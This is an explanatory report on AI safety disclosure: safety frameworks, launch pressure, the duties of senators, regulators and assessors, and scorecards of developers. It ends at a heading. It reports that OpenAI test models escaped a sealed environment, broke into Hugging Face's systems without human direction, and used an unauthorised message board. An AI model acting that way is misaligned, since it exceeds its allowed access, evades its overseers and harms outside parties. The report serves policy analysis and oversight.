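# What AI developers can be asked to disclose about safety review and launch pressure

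## How a new AI model is reviewed and released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Before a company offers a new model to customers, its staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it could act against its instructions. The company itself then judges the results and picks the release date, while competing with others for customers and capital. Outsiders depend largely on what the company chooses to publish about this process, and many now ask companies to disclose more.

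Most of these disclosure requests start from a developer's published safety policy, which says what dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Such a policy is also called a framework, both by companies and in laws. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### From training to release

The release process differs between companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one in detail, dividing a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. Safety review is the internal work of testing a model, judging the results and advising whether the company may use or release it. The example here is OpenAI's model Astra, which went through this process in the summer of 2026.

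Training comes first, and in its later phases developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Many of those tasks involve running code or using software tools, so a capable model can do damage before it is released. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes (closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach). In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to be a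 safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A disclosure duty that begins at public release would not cover internal use before then.

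Testing for danger runs alongside both stages. OpenAI reported for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that its methods include internal tests, work with outside experts and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Staff compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger protection. The two thresholds are High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to do the same during development, whether or not it plans a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the thresholds for biological risk. A model reaches High if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating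 a known biological threat. It can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It confirmed the designation, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. The company said that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

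A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards, which are measures that lower its risk, such as refusals, monitoring or restricted access. For Astra, OpenAI began to monitor every use of the model with tools, which it had previously required only for training and evaluation. Such measures compete directly with the business for computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

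OpenAI's staff then write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of leaders from different departments, reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and advises senior management whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained when it revised its framework. Management may accept or reject this advice when it makes the launch decision, which is whether to release, delay, restrict or cancel the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2025) says it announced in May 2024, sits above management and oversees major releases. The advisers therefore work for the company they advise, and the executives who receive the advice are also responsible for its revenue. Such a process can still stop a launch, as when OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, a later model, because it needed more time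 to meet its safety standards.

At or near release, the developer publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card, reporting on the model's tests and safeguards. A card can include admissions as well as scores. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) noted that ruling out that the models had reached a threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its deployed models together. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, receives regular briefings and may request an outside review of those reports.

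### How safety policies spread

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023 and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. An early official guide, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, also recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies, of which nine contained capability thresholds and eight stated conditions for halting development. From 2025, American states and the European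 Union based legal duties on these voluntary policies, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices matched the new rules. Developers keep revising their policies, and by July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

### Where the pressure to launch comes from

A company that waits while its rival releases may lose customers to a better product. In August 2026 OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that this could put the two on different release timelines while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has called for shared safety thresholds across the industry, partly so that competition for market share does not push developers into excessive risk or leave careful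 companies worse off, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* from РБК-Україна.

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Its commitments to purchases and leases are far larger, at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*). Customers pay largely by use while many of the costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave the company short of cash, a risk that Anthropic described to investors. Anthropic has already committed to spending that depends on growth, which creates pressure to launch models on time, since a late model could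 slow that growth. But it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice the commitments due within a year, so a few weeks' delay to one model would hardly threaten its survival.

Outside investors bring further expectations. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to six chip and technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, which gives many of them a personal interest in the share price.

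On the day Anthropic's shares were listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as it needed over training and deployment and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier interpreted the company's share filing less favorably. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he reads it as showing that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and as telling investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. The promise and this reading can both be true, since a company may refuse to slow down for the industry's sake and still hold back one of its own models that fails a test. But Amodei's promise was new, and only a costly delay would test it.

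Pressure on staff time is harder to see from outside. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It said the extra days had let its teams test more thoroughly, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A reader could fairly see the longer interval as protecting the testers or as loosening the rule. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Several senior safety staff at OpenAI, including the head of safety systems, had left by August. Departures alone do not prove that anyone cut testing short, and an outsider would need staffing records or test dates to find out.

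### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two AI models, one of them unreleased, in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. The models got out and, without a person directing the attack, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and tightened its controls on training and testing. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since called it one of 80 known incidents and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, while OpenAI says every major AI laboratory has had the same problem.

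### Who asks, and what power they have

Members of the public can read what a developer posts and stop using its products, but they cannot compel an answer. Campaigners are in much the same position, though they can attract publicity and go to court. Moran reported that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

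Employees know far more, but talking is also far riskier for them. They can object inside the company, resign, or speak in public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Resignations also have some influence on management, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause.

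Legislators can write letters, hold investigations and pass laws. Two senators wrote to OpenAI on the same day that September, Scripps News reported. Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called on the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. Hawley's letter had behind it the power of congressional committees to subpoena documents and witnesses, while Van Hollen's was a request. OpenAI answered both by pointing to the detailed report it had already published. Congress has been slow to pass laws, which is its greater power, and even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have failed there.

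A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can investigate a company and sue it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from conduct that he calls a public nuisance, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other state lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT's users were already under way. The California complaint is partly about disclosure, since Bonta alleges that the extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them. OpenAI says that it has investigated the problem transparently and will keep working with his office. A court can order the company to hand over internal documents as evidence and to change its practices, which none of the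 other parties can do alone.

Securities law requires a company to tell investors about its material risks before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's filing described them over more than 90 pages. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company said that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. Shareholders who object can do little except sell their shares. The International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters and that the trust chooses a majority of the directors.

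An independent assessor is an outside organisation that checks a developer's safety claims using access the developer gives it to models, records or staff. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assignment, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may question the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No legislator or shareholder has comparable access. However, the contracts that grant this access also limit what the assessors may disclose. Apollo, for example, must let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information before publication, but OpenAI may not request one merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

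## When a demand for disclosure is reasonable

People use the word "transparency" for both the system cards that OpenAI publishes and the access it gives its independent assessors. When a company publishes a document, anyone can read it, but the company chooses its form. Access lets a chosen party examine the evidence directly, usually under a promise of secrecy. Certification is a third arrangement, in which someone who has seen the evidence signs a statement that a particular claim is true, and everyone else relies on that statement. Financial auditors do this for shareholders, who don't see the company's invoices.

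After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published a report and gave outsiders access, but nobody certified its account. It released the technical report, with redactions, on 26 August. It also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days at the company studying what its agents (models that use software on their own to carry out tasks) had done. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that METR took no payment. METR looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July, did not review OpenAI's own investigation and did not establish when OpenAI's staff first knew of the misbehaviour. Readers can learn a great deal from both reports, but no outsider has confirmed that OpenAI's account was complete. When senators asked for more, OpenAI pointed to its published report, which is a poor answer to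 someone who doubts that the report is complete.

House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a private briefing in a letter at the end of July. A private briefing is a weak form of access because the company chooses what to show, although members can ask follow-up questions when an answer is vague.

### Before a launch and after it

Disclosure before a launch can still change the decision, but it is also the hardest to provide, because test results keep coming in until the last days, some weaknesses remain unfixed, and news of a delay could move a listed company's share price. Early disclosure therefore makes most sense when the recipient can act on the information within days and keep it confidential in the meantime. A government testing body could do both, and so could an assessor with the right to say afterwards that the company had launched against its advice.

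After a launch, the record is complete and most of the commercial reasons for secrecy no longer apply. Disclosure then lets the public see what the company knew and judge whether to trust its next launch. The public cannot undo the launch that has already happened, although a developer can still restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers.

Some models are never launched. OpenAI used the main model in the Hugging Face attack only for internal research, as The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* explains. Demands for disclosure about internal deployment therefore need a trigger other than launch, such as a serious incident or a capability threshold.

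### Five tests

Answering a demand for disclosure takes work and can do harm, so a company may fairly ask what the demand is for. Whether the demand is reasonable depends mostly on whether the answer would change what the asker does, whether anyone could check it, how much work it takes to produce, whether it would help an attacker or a rival, and whether staff would write less frankly if they expected outsiders to read their notes.

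In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure rules on subjects from food to finance and found that disclosure works when it fits into decisions people already make. People have to find the information when they are choosing, understand it and choose differently, and the discloser has to notice and improve. One of their successful examples is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post in their windows since 1998. Diners can read it at the door and go elsewhere, and the owner notices the lost business. Daniel Ho and colleagues cast doubt on this example in 2019, arguing that the grades had not reduced food poisoning. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 did much worse, because hardly anyone knew what to do differently when the level was orange.

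A ChatGPT user who reads about biological risk in a system card can do little with the information. Switching to another chatbot would not make that user safer, since a pathogen would threaten everyone. A regulator, an insurer or a researcher with a job offer could do more with it. Askers may object that they cannot know what they would do with an answer until they see it, and that companies behave better when they think someone might look. Both points are fair, but askers can at least name two possible answers and say what they would do after hearing each, and companies will worry less about being watched if nobody ever acts on what they disclose.

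A demand for disclosure can be reasonable even if the asker cannot check the answer immediately. An unproven statement can still be valuable because it commits the company to a claim. If the claim is false, a departing employee or a leaked file may reveal this years later, and American law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a congressional committee's investigation. But the statement must be specific enough to be proven false. Later evidence could disprove "we tested the final version from 3 to 9 June" far more easily than "we test our models rigorously". Askers therefore do better to request dates, numbers and names of documents.

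The main burden of answering outsiders' questions is the time it takes from a few people. Outsiders tend to be least patient with complaints about cost, and they have some reason, since a company that commits hundreds of billions of dollars to computing can afford to answer a letter. But the people who know why a test ended early are the ones who ran it, and in the weeks after an incident they may also be repairing the damage. It is better to ask them for existing documents than for new essays. A company could exploit this by keeping few documents, so outsiders may reasonably ask it to write a dated decision record at each launch, stating who approved the launch, on what evidence, over which objections and against what deadline. The record would be perhaps a page or two, and the people involved know the answers at the time.

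A company might withhold details of an unrepaired weakness, or of exactly what behaviour sets off a monitor, to keep them from attackers, and withhold its training methods to keep them from rivals. But it can also use either reason to hide an embarrassment, and outsiders who have not seen the missing passage cannot tell. Senator Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details about the internal model, which he said took part in 95% of the attack activity. One remedy is to show the passage to someone bound to secrecy who can say whether the stated reason holds. When Hawley sought documents from AI companies about their chatbots in 2025, he offered to discuss a confidentiality agreement for proprietary material, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Secrecy should also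 have a time limit, because once a company has repaired a flaw, an account of it will usually help defenders more than attackers.

The companies' best argument against disclosure is probably that it would make staff less candid. An engineer who expects a prosecutor to read her objection may raise it by phone instead, or copy in a lawyer, and the safety review will be worse as a result. US freedom of information law gives the government similar protection by letting agencies withhold much of the advice that officials write before a decision. However, OpenAI's staff already know that a court may one day read their messages, so letting an assessor read them in confidence adds little risk. Some employees also want their objections on file, as protection if the launch goes wrong. Companies can wait before publishing, and leave out names. Drug regulation provides some evidence on whether people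 would still write frankly under those conditions.

### What drug reviews and the Challenger launch can teach

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug with a new active ingredient, a 2007 law requires it to publish its reviewers' work within thirty days, with trade secrets removed. It must include a summary that notes disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The published documents showed that Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, had overruled the reviewers. Ellis Unger, a senior official, appealed against her decision, but the commissioner, Robert Califf, let it stand. The documents included the reasons on both sides. Five years later, the published reviews of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, again included a statistician's objections,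 so the prospect of publication had evidently not deterred everyone at the agency from recording disagreement.

This is good evidence that an organisation can publish dissent and continue to receive it. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because FDA reviewers are civil servants judging other organisations' products, while OpenAI's reviewers judge their own employer's product and may own its shares. A frank objection from them could also be used as evidence against the company in a lawsuit. Drug reviewers work from clinical trials with fairly settled standards, and AI testing has nothing as firm. Even the FDA generally kept its letters refusing a drug confidential until 2025, so outsiders could study its reasons for approving drugs far more easily than its reasons for refusing them.

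Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) gives reason to doubt that written records will expose pressure. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F because the cold might stop rubber seals in the boosters from closing. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers conferred without NASA on the line and withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

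Vaughan, a sociologist, studied the documents from the official inquiry and concluded that for years engineers had found damage to the seals after flights, analysed it, written it up and judged the risk acceptable. Each judgement made the next one easier, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Managers largely followed the procedures, and the paperwork looked in order because the standard for acceptable risk had already shifted. In her account, schedule pressure mattered mostly as part of the culture in which people made these judgements, so there was little chance of finding a memo in which somebody traded safety for a launch date.

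Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. The Next Web, citing the company's own account, reports that an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May 2026 but did not understand what it meant. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests in July, and the agents soon had the message board again. A decision record written on the day the tests resumed might have looked sensible. A single record can hide a gradual change in standards, so it is worth asking for the same information at every launch: the thresholds, the test dates, and the earlier warnings that staff decided to accept.

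The comparison with Challenger does not hold in other ways. Engineers had one part to worry about and could inspect it after each flight, while a new model may fail in a way that nobody has listed. A developer can often restrict a model after release, but NASA could not call the shuttle back after launch. Vaughan also had two advantages that most people who ask for disclosure lack: a presidential commission had already collected the papers, and she knew from the disaster which ones to read.

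### Who should receive the answer

A demand that would change nothing, or that nobody could check, needs rewriting. If the answer would help an attacker or frighten staff, the asker can often ask for it to go to a different audience. The public should get whatever is easy and safe to publish, since publication can't be undone. Regulators can handle more if they have the staff to read it. The Next Web notes that Europe legally requires serious AI incidents to be reported but has only a small office. OpenAI itself has urged Congress to require testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), so it can hardly object in principle to reporting to a regulator. Independent assessors have the expertise but depend on the company for access. Courts can compel answers, but they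 are slow and usually become involved only after someone has been harmed.

The table shows how the tests might divide the material. Its entries are judgements, and a serious incident would justify more disclosure for several of them.

| Item | Public | Regulator | Independent assessor | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of tests and of the launch decision | At release | Before release | Before release, with test logs | If the timing matters to the case |
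| Capability threshold reached, with reasons | At release | When the company decides | Before release, with full results | In full |
| Test questions and answers on weapons or hacking | Summary | In full, in confidence | In full, in confidence | Under seal |
| Dissent in the safety review | Substance and reply, without names | On request | In full, with interviews | In full, with names if needed |
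| Security weaknesses | After repair | At once, if others are at risk | Where the task requires it | Under seal |
| Launch deadline and any changes to it | After release | On request | Before release | In full |
| Board and committee minutes | Outcome only | Extracts, in an investigation | Extracts about the launch | Relevant parts |
| Staff messages | None | Only in an investigation | Rarely, since interviews tell more | Relevant parts |

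A demand for test dates is the easiest to defend. The dates take almost no effort to produce, don't help attackers or embarrass any individual, and any employee who was there could contradict a false one. They need interpretation, however, because a short test may be adequate for a model that barely differs from the last one. A demand to publish board minutes is the hardest to defend, because directors who expected publication would soon stop recording anything of substance. But a court deciding whether the board ignored a warning has to read the minutes.

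Legislators are hard to place in the table. They have a better claim to an answer than most people because they can change the law, but much of what they learn becomes public, and few of them employ anyone who can read a model's logs. Some of their letters to OpenAI are much better suited to these limits than others.

### The senators' letters

In July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz sent OpenAI twelve questions (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They cited a Washington Post article from ten days earlier, which reported that OpenAI's safety staff had sped through their tests of GPT-4o (recounted in Grassley, 2024). But the senators did not ask how long those tests had taken or who had approved the model's launch.

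The senators first asked about OpenAI's promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research. If the company planned to keep the promise, they wanted it to describe the steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if it did not. OpenAI could therefore avoid giving a number by saying yes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July, two weeks early, that the company would keep its promise over multiple years. Outsiders could not check this because there was no annual figure or end date.

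Two of the senators' narrower questions worked better. In answer to one, OpenAI said it would not enforce agreements that stopped current and former employees from criticising it, except where both sides had made the same promise. Former employees had copies of their contracts and could tell whether that was true. The senators also asked whether government agencies could test OpenAI's next major model before release. The chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was working on early access with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, and the institute announced a signed agreement at the end of August. This question worked because it concerned a specific future act that someone other than OpenAI could confirm, although the answer did not tell the public what the testers would find.

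Hawley's letter of 9 September 2026 was far more demanding, with sixteen questions and a long list of documents to produce, all due by 1 October. According to MeriTalk, he wanted a timestamped account of the Hugging Face incident, the identity of every model involved, and the reasons for continuing the tests after earlier warnings and for giving the outside researchers limited access. These are mostly good questions. Hawley wants AI developers to face the same liability as other manufacturers, and who knew what and when matters a great deal to that liability. The Next Web argues that OpenAI had already published much of what happened, and that the useful remaining questions are why tests restarted on 8 July, who authorised the restart and whether anyone passed on the warning from late May. Three existing documents might answer those remaining questions.

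The document list is harder to defend in full. It covered source code, logs, training materials, internal policies and communications. Hawley's subcommittee, which oversees disaster management, has little use for source code, and a leak would help both attackers and rivals. An assessor could instead read the code and report whether it supports OpenAI's account. A request for communications would be easier to justify if it covered only the people who decided to continue testing and the days when they made that decision. Investigators often ask for too much because they expect a company to bargain. This is understandable, but it gives the company a respectable reason to delay the answers that matter.

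OpenAI has given Hawley no publicly reported reply beyond a press statement pointing to its published report, which ABC News quotes in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). It may have sent him more in private. House Democrats received a written reply on 31 August, but it did not explain who had classified the models' risk level or when, according to Casar (2026). California's attorney general issued a subpoena instead, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. At a hearing Hawley held the day before his deadline, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency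 After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, sent a letter on the same date as Hawley's that comes closer to addressing launch pressure. OpenAI had released Astra six days before, after acknowledging, by his account, that the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones. Blumenthal (2026) asked why OpenAI had gone ahead so soon after the Hugging Face incident. That wording invites a press statement. He could have asked what the Safety Advisory Group had advised about monitoring, and on what date, which OpenAI could answer from its files.

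He also asked whether OpenAI had rejected or failed to carry out any recommendation from its Safety and Security Committee, and wanted the text of each one. Answering yes or no would take little effort and could matter a great deal, because a pattern of rejected advice would strengthen the case for the mandatory outside audits in his own bill. The request for the text is harder to justify, because committee members who expected a senator to publish their advice might put less of it in writing. OpenAI could instead publish the number of rejected recommendations with a short reason for each, and let an independent assessor compare that list with the originals.

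Senator Van Hollen mainly wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have access. He also wanted answers about the safety of the newly released model and an explanation of statements he considered conflicting, according to the opening of his announcement, as carried by Targeted News Service. Agencies are a much better recipient of security details than a senator's office because their staff can test what the company tells them, and they can keep an unfixed weakness secret while warning those at risk.

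Van Hollen's demand is weakest on what the agencies would do once they had access. The White House already had a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release, under Executive Order 14409, but the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (2026) had said in August that there were basic questions about how it worked. Access alone would also tell the public nothing. Van Hollen could have asked for a short public statement from the agencies on whether they had received what they needed and whether they agreed with OpenAI's assessment of the risk. In its press statement, OpenAI did not say whether it would give the agencies access.

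## Arguments for and against publishing safety policies

Outsiders learn the most from a test date or a decision record when the developer has already committed to a course of action. Developers make those commitments in their published safety policies. METR compared the twelve policies that existed in December 2025 and sorted their contents into nine common elements.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Policies with it, of 12 |
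|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection | 9 |
| Model weight security | How it will prevent theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Safeguards against misuse | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
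| Capability elicitation | Testing hard enough to bring out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the policy | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, oversight and revisions. Fewer say when they would stop, and only seven commit to testing for a model's full abilities, even though a model can easily score below a threshold if nobody tests it hard. The count also doesn't measure how firmly each company committed. For instance, METR lists xAI among the nine companies with thresholds, but xAI wrote only that it "may utilize" them.

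### One clause, word by word

"We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold," OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized."

OpenAI's trigger is that a model "reach a High capability threshold". For biological and chemical weapons, this means the model must give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", or help that the person could not have got otherwise. OpenAI measures this against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Since that baseline is fixed, OpenAI can't argue that a model falls below the threshold just because rival models already give the same help. Meta's threshold, by contrast, applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" an attack, so a dangerous rival already on the market could take Meta's own model out of scope. The weak word in OpenAI's definition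 is "meaningful", which has no number attached. Two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the model had reached High.

The duty is "do not deploy", which delays a release but not training. For training, High requires only security controls. The clause alone also leaves unclear whether "deploy" includes use by OpenAI's own staff, which the company elsewhere calls internal deployment. Because the duty applies "until" a condition is met, the delay has no fixed length and could last a week or a year.

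The sentence does not name who decides, but OpenAI does so elsewhere in the document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the document as making OpenAI's leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse its decisions. In practice, "sufficiently minimized" means that OpenAI's executives are satisfied and the board has not objected.

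In April 2025, OpenAI added to its safety policy that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. This exception is in a different part of the document from the clause it affects, so someone who read only the clause would not know that a competitor's conduct could loosen it.

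A tighter version of the clause would name the test and the result that counts as High, explicitly cover internal use, have a named committee make the judgement, and require a public notice whenever OpenAI used the exception. But OpenAI could break such a clause by accident much more easily, which is presumably one reason few developers write them. The threat of enforcement may make developers even more cautious.

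### What the scorecards measure

Several groups have graded developers on what they publish. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the text of the twelve policies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven outside experts graded companies more broadly, in six areas that included their safety policies, their testing and their treatment of whistleblowers. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) assessed how much developers disclose about their models, from the sources of the training data to how customers use the product. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched for public evidence that companies had kept eight promises they made to the US government from 2023 onward.

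| Scorecard | What it graded | Highest | Typical | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 policies, on 65 criteria | Anthropic, 34% | Median 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, on 37 indicators, with evidence to 3 June 2026 | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) | Median D- (0.88) | Mistral, F (0.33) |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, on 100 indicators | IBM, 95 | Average 40.7 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
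| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, on 30 indicators, with evidence to the end of 2024 | OpenAI, 83% | Average 53% | Apple, 13% |

The policies scored low partly because the criteria were demanding. Stelling and colleagues adapted them from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their practices, and marked a company down for writing "may" where it could have written "will". They also graded the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its 2026 revision. Small differences in any of these scores mean little. For example, OpenAI's 2.28 in the *AI Safety Index* is just below the boundary for a C+, and the index lists it as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

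Comparisons over time need similar care. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reported rising scores and suggested that the index was helping to improve disclosure. A year later the average had fallen from 58 to 40.7. Some of the decline was real, since in 2025 AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, as it had in 2024. But the two averages do not measure quite the same thing, because Wan and colleagues had also rewritten the indicators, added new companies, and gathered the information for six companies themselves instead of relying on reports from those companies.

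Rankings also depend on what is assessed. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed only the policies and put Meta (21%), whose policy has more explicit commitments, marginally ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). The Future of Life Institute's panel also considered research, testing and system cards, where DeepMind is stronger, and gave DeepMind a C and Meta a D+.

These scorecards are less independent than they look. SaferAI supplied criteria and evidence for the Future of Life Institute's grades on safety policies, although the panel did the scoring. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both disclosure studies. SaferAI also helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its policy, which then came third of the twelve. The researchers disclose this, but it shows how much a company can gain by learning what the graders want. Wan and colleagues likewise found that companies that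 prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher.

The most serious limit is that the graders mostly saw documents. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Several companies also earned full marks for watermarking, which labels AI-made images and audio, because they made no models that generate either. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that buyers should not treat the grades as certificates of how safely a model performs.

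The Hugging Face incident is a rough check on how well the grades track conduct. OpenAI led the risk assessment category in the index published that same month, so the incident would have badly surprised a reader who relied on the ranking. The index's written comments gave better warning than the grade. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use", and the institute recommended assessing internal risks before such use began. That recommendation addressed a risk close to what went wrong, since the attack came mainly from an internal research model.

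### The case for publishing

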